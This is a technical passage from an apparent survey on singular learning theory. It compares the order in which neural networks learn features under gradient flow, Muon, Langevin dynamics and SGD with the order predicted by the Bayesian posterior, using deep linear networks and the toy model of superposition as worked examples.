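Levine posed this gap as an open problem in September 2026, under the name "Opposing staircases". Levine asks for the right local measure of complexity at the saddle where a deep linear network has learned its $k$ strongest modes, its value there, and a proof or refutation that it increases as the loss decreases. Levine suggests a two-sided exponent as one candidate. It is based on the volume of settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of $L(w^*)$, above or below, instead of all settings with a loss up to $L(w^*)+\epsilon$. This volume does shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The algebraic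 definition of $\lambda$ also covers this case, since it applies to any real-analytic function that is zero at the point but not everywhere around it. Kurumadani's *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) states the definition in this general form.

### The two-sided exponent is 1 at every two-layer saddle

A direct calculation shows that this candidate cannot rank the saddles of a two-layer network. The calculation considers the volume of nearby parameter settings with $|D|\le\epsilon$, where $D(w)=L(w)-L(w^*)$ is the difference in loss from the saddle $w^*$.

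This volume cannot shrink faster than $\epsilon$. Some settings near the saddle have $D>0$ and others have $D<0$, so a surface with $D=0$ separates them. Near the saddle, the slope of the loss is at most some constant $K$, so every setting within a distance $\epsilon/K$ of the surface has $|D|\le\epsilon$. These settings form a layer whose volume is at least proportional to $\epsilon$, so the exponent is at most 1.

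The volume also cannot shrink much more slowly. Every saddle of a two-layer linear network has a direction of negative curvature. It must have one of positive curvature too, because the curvatures in all weight directions never add up to less than zero. A smooth change of coordinates then gives

$$D = uv+g(z),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two coordinates, $z$ stands for all the others and $g$ is some function. For any fixed $z$, the values of $u$ and $v$ with $|uv+g(z)|\le\epsilon$ fill an area of at most a constant times $\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon)$. Adding up over $z$ gives a bound of the same form for the whole volume, so the exponent is at least 1.

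The two-sided exponent at a saddle is therefore exactly 1, whichever modes the network has learned. At the end of training, where the loss can go no lower, the exponent is the ordinary learning coefficient. In the running example the exponents are 1, 1, 1 and 4.5, so the only increase is at the last step. The multiplicity is also 1 at every saddle, so it doesn't distinguish them either. The argument for the upper limit relies only on smoothness, so it also applies to networks of any depth and to nonlinear networks with smooth activations. In all of these, a saddle with both higher and lower loss nearby has a two-sided exponent of at most 1.

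This rules out one candidate for two layers but leaves the rest of Levine's problem open. No solution appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

### Other ways to assign a number

Three other measures are easy to compute for the running example, using the counts and coefficients above.

| Measure | No modes | Strongest mode | Strongest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided exponent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
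| Exponent after removing downhill directions | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Exponent within the $k$-unit network | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Exponent for computing nearly the same map | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Removing the downhill directions makes every saddle look like a minimum, but the loss curves upward in nine directions at each of these four points, so the result is again a flat line.

If the coefficient is computed within the $k$-unit network, it rises in steps, as Levine describes. The saddle is a minimum of that narrower network, so its coefficient is well defined. However, a smooth prior on all 18 weights gives zero probability to the settings that a narrower network could reproduce by leaving units out, so the coefficient describes the posterior of a different model. Restricting the network also fails when training pauses at a rank-one saddle that is not the best rank-one solution. Such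 a point is a saddle even for a network with one hidden unit, so the coefficient is again undefined.

One can instead ignore the loss and measure the volume of nearby parameter settings whose maps differ from the saddle's map by a squared difference of at most $\epsilon$. At any saddle, this volume shrinks with $\epsilon$, and its exponent is the coefficient of the three-unit network for a target of rank $k$. The exponent rises at first but does not change when the network learns its last mode, and it is the same for all saddles of equal rank. It describes the posterior for data generated by the saddle's map, not for the network's training data.

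None of these measures is satisfactory, because no theorem connects any of them to the posterior for the actual data the way Watanabe's theorem connects $\lambda$ at a minimum.

### What the sampling estimator reports

Exact coefficients are known for few models, so researchers usually estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. Lau and colleagues start at a trained setting $w^*$ and take noisy gradient steps that approximately sample from

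$$p(w)\propto\exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Bigr),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The factor $\beta$ flattens the posterior, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back toward $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss, rescaled:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

At a bowl-shaped minimum with a weak pull, each weight raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$, so $d$ weights give the correct value, $\hat\lambda=d/2$. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates closely matched the exact coefficients in linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, used linear networks to compare five sampling methods and found that the most accurate one adjusts each weight's step size according to its recent gradients. They note that existing convergence theorems do not explain this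 success, because the theorems assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and the gradient of a linear network with two or more layers exceeds it.

The estimator's definition and the theorem behind it both assume that $w^*$ is a local minimum. The formula still returns a number at a saddle, and Levine suggests running it along a simulated staircase as a first check. We can work out what it should return for the running example. If $n=100{,}000$, then $n\beta$ is about 8,686.

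If the pull is weak and the sampler runs long enough, the weights leave the saddle and settle near a global minimum. The average loss is then lower than the loss at $w^*$, and

$$\hat\lambda\approx4.5-n\beta\,\Delta L,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the loss at the saddle minus the loss at the minimum. This is a large negative number at every saddle in the example.

A strong pull keeps the weights near $w^*$. For that, $\gamma$ must exceed $n\beta$ times the steepest downward curvature, which is 0.3 at the origin, so it must be above about 2,600. A direction with curvature $\mu$ then contributes

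$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

to the estimate, and the contribution is negative if $\mu$ is. At the origin, the curvatures come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. The negative member of each pair counts for more, because the sampler wanders further in that direction, so the total is below zero. At later saddles, the positive contributions are larger. The table gives the results of this calculation for balanced weights.

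| Modes learned | $\hat\lambda$ with a weak pull | $\hat\lambda$ with $\gamma=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | −604 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | −213 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | −39 | 0.9 |
| all | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Both columns rise as the loss falls, but neither rise is evidence for opposing staircases. With a weak pull, the estimate is the loss curve turned upside down and multiplied by $n/\log n$. With a strong pull, it mostly follows the sum of all curvatures, which for balanced weights here is six times the total strength of the learned modes. That sum depends on the coordinates, whereas Lau and colleagues proved that a true local learning coefficient does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. For example, doubling $W_2$ and halving $W_1$ roughly doubles the sum but leaves the network's input-output map unchanged.

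A negative estimate therefore suggests that the sampler has found points with lower loss than $w^*$, but a positive one does not guarantee that $w^*$ is a minimum. Repeating the estimate with other settings is a better test. When the number of examples rises from 10,000 to 100,000, a true coefficient should hardly change, but the part of the weak-pull estimate that comes from the loss grows eightfold. The same caution applies to estimates along real training runs, where nobody knows in advance which checkpoints are near saddles.

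## Computing both orders in one linear model

In a linear network, formulas exist for both the waiting times of gradient flow and the learning coefficients, so we can compute the two orders and compare them. For that reason, Levine suggests connecting the two theories in this model first. The sample sizes below are calculations from the transition rule, not published experimental results.

The network again has three inputs, three outputs and modes of strength 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The inputs are whitened, and each output has Gaussian noise of variance one. Suppose a Bayesian chooses among four versions of the network, with zero, one, two or three hidden units, and considers them equally probable before seeing data. Comparing separate networks avoids the need to define $\lambda$ at a saddle.

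The coefficients of the four versions are 0, 2.5, 4 and 4.5, as before. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, give the coefficient for $M$ inputs, $N$ outputs and rank $k$ as $k(N+M-k)/2$. The coefficient is lower if the true map has rank below $k$. This makes the formula circular in practice, because computing the penalty for a rank requires already knowing the true rank. Here the target has rank three, so the formula holds for all four versions.

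### Where the orders agree

The rule says that a step in rank happens when the loss it saves, times $n$, equals the added $\lambda$ times $\log n$.

| Step | Loss saved | Added $\lambda$ | Critical sample size | Half-rise time in gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 to 1 | 0.045 | 2.5 | 321 | 21 |
| Rank 1 to 2 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 460 | 31 |
| Rank 2 to 3 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 647 | 58 |

Both processes add the modes one at a time, strongest first. Rising rank alone is weak evidence of a connection, because the transition rule permits only moves toward higher $\lambda$. But neither process skips a rank, and both add the same mode at each step, which is stronger evidence.

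The timing agrees less well. Gradient flow learns a mode of strength 0.2 at about $t=31$ whether or not the target also contains a stronger mode. In the posterior, the same mode needs 460 examples if it enters second but 842 if it enters first, because the first hidden unit adds 2.5 to $\lambda$ and the second adds only 1.5. A conversion from training time to sample size that fits one target will therefore fail on another, even in this simple model.

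### How far to trust the sample sizes

The large-$n$ formula has several sources of error at a few hundred examples. One is that it replaces the loss on the sample with its average over all possible data. For a mode of strength $s$, the total loss saved on $n$ examples averages $ns^2/2$ but varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt n$. At the first transition, the average is 14.4 and the standard deviation is 5.4. At the last, they are 3.2 and 2.5, so in many datasets that transition will occur far from $n = 647$.

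Another error comes from the bounded terms. Chen and colleagues group them with the $\log\log n$ term and treat the sum as a constant. The $\log\log n$ term is zero in this example, but the bounded terms can still matter. If they favored three units over two by just 1, the last transition would move from 647 examples to about 399, below the 460 needed for rank two, and the posterior would skip rank two.

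Drton and Plummer warn that the bounded terms are generally very hard to estimate in singular models, but we can estimate them for the first step. With a standard Gaussian prior on every weight, and ignoring sampling noise, these terms favor rank one over rank zero by about 2.9, which lowers the first critical sample size from 321 to about 241.

### Nearly equal strengths

Now let the strengths be 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. The first hidden unit still adds 2.5 to $\lambda$, while the other two together add only 2 and reduce the loss nearly twice as much. According to the rule, a sample large enough to justify the first unit is more than large enough to justify all three. The posterior therefore jumps from rank zero to rank three, at about $n=186$. At that point, ranks one and two each have a free energy about 4.7 higher than ranks zero and three, which makes them less than 1% as probable.

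Gradient flow still passes through every rank if the initial weights are small enough. But with two layers, the weights must start below about $2\times10^{-29}$ for each mode to reach 90% of its final value before the next reaches 10%. At any practical initialization scale, the loss would fall in a single drop.

The posterior passes through every rank in this network only if the first strength is at least 1.29 times the second, and the second at least 1.73 times the third. The early ranks are easier to separate in larger networks. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the first two units add 99.5 and 98.5 to $\lambda$, so the strongest mode needs to be only about half a percent stronger than the second.

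The predicted jump is much less secure than the agreement in the first example. The coefficient of 2.5 for rank one is right only if the data determine which direction the single unit has learned. With 186 examples they barely do, since replacing the strongest mode with the weakest raises the total loss by only 1.1. The data therefore put almost no constraint on two of the five dimensions of the rank-one maps, and the effective coefficient is closer to 1.5.

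This lower value is exact when all three strengths are equal. Many rank-one maps then fit equally well, and the coefficients of the four versions are 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5. If we apply these values to strengths of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, the transitions come separately, at about 171, 187 and 203 examples. The same rule therefore predicts either one jump or three close steps, depending on whether we treat the modes as distinguishable. Weaker signals would move the transition to larger samples, but the jump would become reliable only slowly. If we scale all three strengths down so that the transition occurs at a million examples, confusing the strongest mode with the weakest still adds only about 2.9 to the free energy.

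With exactly equal strengths, gradient flow from aligned, balanced weights learns all three modes in one drop in the loss. In the posterior, all four versions tie in free energy at the same sample size, about 460 if each strength is 0.2. Rank zero has the lowest free energy below that size, and rank three has the lowest above it. Both processes therefore skip the intermediate ranks, although the bounded terms could briefly give an intermediate rank the lowest free energy as the sample size grows.

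### Two features in opposite orders

So far the inputs have had the same variance. The next example, chosen to make the orders conflict, is a diagonal linear network with two independent inputs. Each coefficient is the product of its own two weights. The first input has variance 4 and a true coefficient of 0.05, and the second has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 0.15. The output noise again has variance 1, and the choice is now among networks that use neither input, one of them, or both.

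| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average product of input and output | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Half-rise time in gradient flow | 27 | 40 |
| Loss saved | 0.005 | 0.01125 |
| Critical sample size | 647 | 244 |

The half-rise times assume that both coefficients start at $10^{-6}$. Gradient flow learns the first feature and then the second. The posterior adds them in the opposite order. At leading order, it never favors the network with only the first feature, because that network has the same $\lambda$ (1/2) as the network with only the second feature but a higher loss.

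The orders differ because early growth under gradient flow follows the correlation $c$ between input and output, as with the unwhitened modes earlier, while the Bayesian order follows the loss saved, which is $c^2/(2v)$ for an input of variance $v$. Of two features that save the same loss, gradient flow first learns the one whose input has the larger variance. The orders conflict when one feature has the larger correlation, but by a factor smaller than the square root of the ratio of its input variance to the other's. Here the correlations differ by a factor of 1.33 and that square root is 2.

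Changing the units of the first input removes the disagreement. If we divide its values by two, its variance becomes 1, its coefficient 0.1 and its correlation with the output 0.1. The network can still express the same functions, and learning the feature reduces the loss by the same amount. But gradient flow now learns the second feature first, which matches the posterior's order. Standardizing inputs, a common step before training, would therefore hide the disagreement.

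A similar mismatch occurs in networks that combine data from two sensors. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes a "superficial modality preference", in which the sensor a network learns first does not depend on which one lowers the loss more. In the paper's toy task, the network first learned the sensor that lowered the loss less.

The two features in the table add equally to $\lambda$, so their order in the posterior depends only on their losses. A difference in complexity can also reverse the order, even when all inputs are whitened. Suppose a model has two separate parts. One is a linear network with ten inputs and ten outputs, whose target has a single mode of strength 0.3. The other has one input, one output and a mode of strength 0.1. Gradient flow learns the stronger mode first.

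The posterior adds the weaker mode first because that mode saves more loss per unit of $\lambda$, which determines the order under the free energy. The stronger mode saves nine times as much loss, but it adds 9.5 to $\lambda$, compared with 0.5 for the weaker mode, because its input and output directions must each be specified among ten dimensions. The critical sample size is about 647 for the weaker mode and about 1,551 for the stronger one. The difference in $\lambda$ therefore changes the Bayesian order, and gradient flow does not follow that order.

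### Changing only the optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Developers have used Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, to train some large language models. Gradient descent changes each weight matrix in proportion to its gradient. Muon keeps the gradient's singular directions but sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately one, so each of those directions gets a step of about the same size.

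Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied what this does to the order of learning. For the theory they used a simplified version without momentum (the running average of past gradients), in the limit of small steps. They credit the result for linear networks largely to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. Starting from aligned weights near zero, the two weights of every mode grow at the same constant rate until the mode is complete. The learned amount of a mode of strength $s$ is therefore

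$$a(t)=\min(t^2,s).$$

Under simplified Muon, all modes grow together, and the weakest finishes first. In the running example, the modes finish at times 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55, from weakest to strongest. At $t=0.32$ every mode has reached strength 0.1, and the loss is 0.025. Gradient flow pauses at the same loss, but its map has rank one there, while simplified Muon's has rank three.

*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) finds the same order from small random weights. The weights first align with each other and with the target, and then all the modes grow at the same rate without passing near intermediate saddles. The paper supports this with calculations and simulations, but not a complete proof.

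Both optimizers use the same data, network and loss, so the posterior is the same for both. It can match the order of gradient flow or the order in which modes finish under simplified Muon, but not both. The agreement in the first example therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the geometry of the loss.

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, using the full version of Muon. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with an added lit pixel whose position also revealed the correct label. They tested it on images in which the digit and the pixel indicated different labels. The SGD-trained network followed the digit more often, and the Muon-trained network followed the pixel more often. Which optimizer learned the digit better depended on the pixel's brightness in training. On images without the pixel, SGD reached the higher peak accuracy when the training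 pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was brighter.

In another experiment, a linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats after training on only some of the pairings. SGD found a shared solution of approximately rank four, which also worked for the unseen pairings. The simplified version of Muon fitted the training pairings equally well, but its solution had a higher effective rank (a smooth count of how many singular values matter) and failed on the unseen ones.

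Small training batches can bring the strongest-first order back. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) point out that the results for simplified Muon assume exact gradients, computed from all the data at once. A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. If the true gradient along a mode is small compared with the noise, the estimate has the wrong sign almost half the time. Muon's steps along that mode then partly cancel, and the average step is approximately proportional to the true gradient.

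For a two-layer network with strong noise, they derived the average growth of a mode, in rescaled time, as

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\sqrt a\,(s-a).$$

From near-zero weights, the modes of strength 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are half learned at times 3.2, 3.9 and 5.6. The strongest mode is again learned first, but all three start growing at once, and there is no plateau that lengthens as the initial weights shrink. Simulated small-batch training showed longer delays than this equation predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest this may be because their noise model treats all directions alike. In their equations, adding layers separates the modes further, and in the limit of infinite depth the equations take the same form as gradient flow in a two-layer network.

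Restoring the order does not fully restore gradient flow's solution. Jacobs and Burkholz showed that in a two-layer diagonal network with small initial weights, noisy Muon minimizes the sum of $|\beta_i|^{3/2}$ among the coefficients that fit the data. Gradient flow minimizes the sum of $|\beta_i|$, which favors sparse solutions more strongly. With $L$ layers, noisy Muon's exponent is $1+1/L$, so the difference shrinks with depth.

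They also found lower effective ranks after small-batch training with Muon in an image model and a language model. In the 162-million-weight language model, making the batches four times larger raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they increased the learning rate in proportion. These measurements were of trained networks, so they do not directly test the order in which the networks learned their features.

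## When noisy gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling

For one training algorithm, the connection to a posterior is exact. Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with weight decay (a steady pull of every weight toward zero) and random Gaussian kicks:

$$dw = -\nabla L_n(w)\,dt - \gamma w\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dB .$$

Here $B$ is Brownian motion, $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay, and the temperature $T$ is the strength of the kicks. After a long time, the probability density of the weights is proportional to

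$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{L_n(w)}{T}-\frac{\gamma\|w\|^2}{2T}\Bigr).$$

To see why, let $p(w)$ be the density of many independent runs, and let $U$ be the loss plus $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w\|^2$. The gradient carries runs downhill at the rate $p\nabla U$, and the kicks spread them away from crowded regions at the rate $T\nabla p$. When $p\propto e^{-U/T}$, these two flows cancel everywhere, so the density stops changing.

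This density is the posterior $\varphi(w)e^{-nL_n(w)}$ if $T=1/n$ and the prior is Gaussian with variance $T/\gamma$. With 1,000 examples and a prior variance of one, $T$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.001. At any other temperature, the density is a tempered posterior, which weights the data as if there were $1/T$ examples.

The match between noisy gradient descent and Bayesian sampling depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) sums the squared errors, so doubling the dataset doubles the weight of the data relative to the prior. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) averages them, so the total weight of the data stays the same as the dataset grows, unless $T$ is lowered too.

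The result needs only mild conditions on how the loss grows far from the origin. But computers take finite steps, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* cites a proof of convergence to the posterior that assumes the step size shrinks during the run.

### One algorithm, two orders

The posterior describes where Langevin dynamics ends up, but the dynamics can follow a staircase before getting there. In the diagonal network with uncorrelated inputs and target coefficients 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, gradient flow that starts with every weight at exactly zero would stay at this saddle forever. In Langevin dynamics with $T=\gamma=10^{-6}$, the noise acts like small initial weights, with an effective initialization scale of about $\sqrt{T/s}$ for a coefficient of size $s$. In a typical run, the three coefficients are half learned after about 21, 30 and 53 units of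 time.

The run thus learns the strongest coefficient first, as gradient flow does. But its long-run distribution is the posterior for a million examples. In that posterior, all three coefficients are close to their targets, and the intermediate stages have almost no probability.

Langevin dynamics can also follow the Bayesian order. Suppose $T$ falls so slowly that the weights always have time to reach the long-run distribution for the current temperature, and $\gamma$ falls in proportion to $T$, which keeps the prior fixed. The run then passes through the posteriors for larger and larger samples.

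These two schedules produce opposite learning orders in the earlier two-feature example. At a fixed low temperature, the network usually learns the feature with the larger correlation first. Under slow cooling, it learns the other feature first, which is also the order in the posterior. The exact link to the posterior therefore doesn't determine the order of learning, which depends on how the temperature changes during training.

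### Removing the noise before or after waiting

Saddle-to-saddle theorems describe training without noise over a finite time, which grows as the initial weights shrink. Noisy gradient descent needs unlimited time at a fixed temperature to sample from the posterior. Even running gradient flow forever can give a different result from running noisy gradient descent forever and then taking the noise to zero.

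A single weight is enough to show this. Let the loss be

$$L(w) = 0.64 - 0.24w^2 - 0.08w^3 + 0.06w^4 .$$

The loss has a shallow valley at $w=-1$, where it equals 0.54, a hilltop at $w=0$, where it equals 0.64, and a deep valley at $w=2$, where it equals zero. The weight starts at $w=-0.5$. If we remove the noise before waiting, the weight rolls to $-1$ and stays there. If we wait first at $T=0.01$, the chance of finding the weight in the shallow valley falls below one in $10^{23}$. Lowering the temperature afterwards makes that chance even smaller.

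How long we would have to wait follows from a formula reviewed in *Kramers' law* (2011). The mean time to leave the shallow valley is about

$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{L''(-1)\,|L''(0)|}}\;e^{0.1/T},$$

where 0.1 is the height of the barrier. This is 1,600 units of time at $T=0.02$, 235,000 at $T=0.01$ and five billion at $T=0.005$. These temperatures correspond to only 50, 100 and 200 examples. The much larger difference in loss between the valleys, 0.54, does not appear in the formula.

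Singular models have many flat directions, which make the Eyring–Kramers formula unreliable. Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, point out that the formula gives a time of zero or infinity when one of the curvatures it uses is zero, and they derive corrected versions.

Lavie and colleagues calculated the posterior of a one-layer attention model that learns to copy the previous token, a component of the "induction heads" that let language models continue patterns in their input. They took the limit of infinite training time first, then the limit of zero noise. Ordinary training corresponds to the reverse order, and the results can differ if a run gets stuck in a local minimum.

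For each dataset size, they trained ten networks with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight. They then discarded runs that had stopped at a local minimum above the lowest loss, using only the loss and not whether the attention pattern matched the theory. With softmax attention, the standard kind, no run got stuck. The runs they kept agreed closely with the calculated posterior.

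They also ran Langevin dynamics, but started it from the solutions Adam had found. With unlimited time the starting point would not matter, but in a finite run it can. The agreement between Adam and Langevin dynamics is therefore weaker evidence than each method's agreement with the calculation. All of these comparisons use finished networks at different dataset sizes, so they don't test the order of learning within a run.

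The outputs of a network may settle long before its weights do. *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that in wide networks, once the loss has settled, averaging the outputs over several passes through the data should be enough to sample them accurately. Sampling the weights could take far longer, because they would have to move between minima. But this argument is also about the end of training.

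### The noise in ordinary SGD

The noise in SGD comes from random batches of examples and differs from the noise in Langevin dynamics. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives a tempered posterior for SGD, but only by assuming that the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point in parameter space.

In deep linear networks, Corlouer and colleagues' model, whose noise varies with the weights, describes SGD more accurately, both during learning and at the end. If the labels are exact, the noise fades away and each mode settles at its correct value, as under gradient flow. If they are noisy, the long-run distribution along each mode has approximately the Langevin form. So even in a linear network, SGD resembles a Bayesian sampler only when the noise persists.

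The paper also cites two earlier findings about degenerate solutions. In deep linear networks, SGD noise does not let the weights return from a lower rank to a higher one, whereas Langevin noise sometimes does. SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, also slows down along degenerate directions and can get stuck there.

### Late SGD as diffusion through a porous material

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, include this slowing in a model of late training. They compare SGD to a particle diffusing through porous rock, where the pores are regions of low loss. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the start grows like $t^{1/2}$. In their model it grows like

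$$t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient and the spectral dimension $d_s$ describes how fast the run reaches new regions. The exponent is below one half if $d_s<\lambda$.

They then coarse-grain the motion over a length $\xi$ and obtain a diffusion coefficient $D=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}$. In a region where $D$ is constant, the long-run density of SGD is proportional to $e^{-L_n/D}$, in units that absorb the learning rate. $D$ acts as a temperature that depends on the local geometry. Raising this density to the power $nD$ and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. SGD's solutions can be more concentrated than the posterior because some regions are too hard for SGD to reach.

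Evidence that late SGD slows down in this way comes from several kinds of network. Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, three language models trained on children's stories, and three image networks fine-tuned on a reduced version of ImageNet. The power law fitted well in nearly all the main tests, with $r^2$ of at least 0.98 for the language and fine-tuned image models.

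But a good fit does not confirm the role of $\lambda$. The value of $d_s$ was calculated by multiplying the measured exponent by $2\lambda$, so checking that it is at most $\lambda$ only confirms that the exponent is at most one half. The fine-tuned image networks had almost stopped moving. Their exponent was 0.004 or less, so training 100 times longer would increase the distance by about 2% at most. Across networks trained on digits with SGD, $\lambda$ correlated strongly with the total distance traveled. This is better evidence for its role because the comparison doesn't rely on the diffusion model. The correlation was much weaker with Adam.

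Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the posterior itself on one toy problem, separating two interlocking half-moons of points. They trained 500 small ReLU networks from different random weights, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the solutions with its share of an approximate posterior. SGD favored a different cluster than the posterior did. After they corrected for $D$ with $\xi=0.5$, the shares nearly matched (Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009).

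This is weak support for the general claim. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi$ based on how well the distributions agreed, and they started the posterior sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest $\lambda$. The sampler may therefore have missed regions that SGD never reached, where the two distributions should differ most. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they limit the result to plain SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists".

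In an earlier paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?*, Mingard et al. (2021) compared the functions that networks compute instead of their weights. They found that a function's posterior probability is the main factor in how often SGD finds it, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size. Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer their model as an explanation.

### Drifting toward more degenerate solutions

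Once the loss reaches its minimum, noise can still move the weights among equally good solutions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, from August 2026, describes this motion in the low-temperature limit. It divides the minima into strata by their learning coefficient $\lambda$ and multiplicity $m$. One stratum is deeper, or more degenerate, than another if its $\lambda$ is smaller, or if their $\lambda$ values are equal and its $m$ is larger.

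Consider two weights with loss $x^4y^2$, which is zero on both axes. Near a typical point of the $x$-axis the loss grows like $y^2$, so $\lambda=1/2$. Near a typical point of the $y$-axis it grows like $x^4$, so $\lambda=1/4$. Start on the $x$-axis at $x=1$. The kicks keep $y$ slightly away from zero, within a band whose width is proportional to $1/x^2$. The band widens toward the origin, so more of the nearby low-loss settings lie in that direction. Averaging over the fast motion of $y$ gives

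$$dx \approx -\frac{2}{x}\,dt' + \sqrt2\,dB, \qquad t'=Tt .$$

The pull grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero. The weights reach the origin after about $0.5/T$ units of training time on average, and from then on they move along the $y$-axis, where $\lambda$ is lower. When the loss is $a^2b^2$, as in the two-weight network with target zero, $\lambda$ is the same on both axes, but the point where they cross has a higher multiplicity, and the weights end up trapped there.

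For a general analytic loss, the theorem gives a limiting random motion on each stratum. A path can leave its stratum only by moving into a deeper one or by leaving the region under study. This suggests that the weights move into deeper strata until they reach the deepest one connected to their starting point through equally good solutions. But the posterior also gives weight to solutions that no such path can reach.

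The theorem does not prove that Langevin dynamics itself converges to this motion, or that the pieces on different strata join into one process. It also assumes equal noise in all directions. Ordinary SGD has no noise at a solution that fits every training example exactly, so it would not drift there without another source of randomness. The strata are defined by the loss on a fixed dataset, whereas the $\lambda$ in Watanabe's formula is defined by the loss averaged over all possible data.

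### Three time scales

At low temperature, noisy gradient descent takes very different amounts of time to leave a saddle, drift among equally good solutions and cross a barrier. The table uses the two-weight network with $s=1$ started at zero, the loss $x^4y^2$ with $x$ started at 1, and the single weight with two valleys.

| Process | Growth as $T$ falls | $T=0.001$ | $T=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
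| Leaving a saddle | $\log(1/T)$ | 4 | 5 |
| Drifting among equal minima | $1/T$ | 500 | 5,000 |
| Crossing a barrier of 0.1 | $e^{0.1/T}$ | $3\times10^{44}$ | $2\times10^{435}$ |

Saddle-to-saddle theory covers the first process, and the theorem on strata covers the second. The porous-diffusion model also applies late in training, within a region where $\lambda$ is roughly constant, so it doesn't describe the transitions between phases. Where barriers separate the phases, Langevin dynamics matches the full posterior only after runs have had time to cross the barriers.

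The first two processes also tend to change complexity in opposite directions. Leaving a saddle usually adds a feature and lowers the loss, while drifting lowers $\lambda$ without changing the loss. The drift agrees with the Bayesian preference for low $\lambda$ among equally good solutions. But it begins only after the network reaches a minimum, so it cannot explain why the network learned simple solutions first.

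## Testing whether training transitions have Bayesian counterparts

The theory of noisy training does not settle whether networks learn in the Bayesian order, so researchers have looked for that order in training runs. Chen and colleagues chose a model small enough to train, sample from its posterior and classify many of its critical points. They asked whether each drop in the loss during training has a corresponding Bayesian transition.

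### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition, introduced by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, has to pass six features through two numbers. Each input has one active feature, picked at random, with a value between 0 and 1. The network tries to reproduce its input with

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b),$$

where $W$ has two rows and six columns and $b$ holds six biases, which makes 18 weights in all. Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. If feature $i$ has value $x$, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i\,x+b_j)$, which should be $x$ for $j=i$ and zero otherwise. Arrows at right angles or wider don't interfere, but only four arrows fit into the plane that way. With more arrows, negative biases suppress the interference and longer arrows make up for what the biases take away.

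Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons of arrows are critical points of the loss. The 4-gon reproduces four features perfectly and omits two. The 5-gon omits one feature, and the 6-gon represents all six slightly inaccurately. An omitted feature can also have a positive bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs a small constant for it, which lowers the loss slightly.

| Critical point | Loss | $\lambda$ |
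|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 0.11111 | about 5.3 (estimate) |
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

For the last three, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The hexagon has 17 such directions, since rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss. At the pentagon, the ignored feature's arrow and bias can also move slightly without changing the loss, which leaves 14. None of these three points has a downhill direction, so $\lambda$ is well defined there, unlike at the saddles of linear networks.

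### The switch from pentagon to hexagon

Chen and colleagues tested the earlier prediction of a switch at 601 examples by drawing posterior samples for ten datasets at each sample size and sorting the samples by the number of arrows on the outer boundary. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. A version with five features also showed the predicted switch from 4-gon to pentagon.

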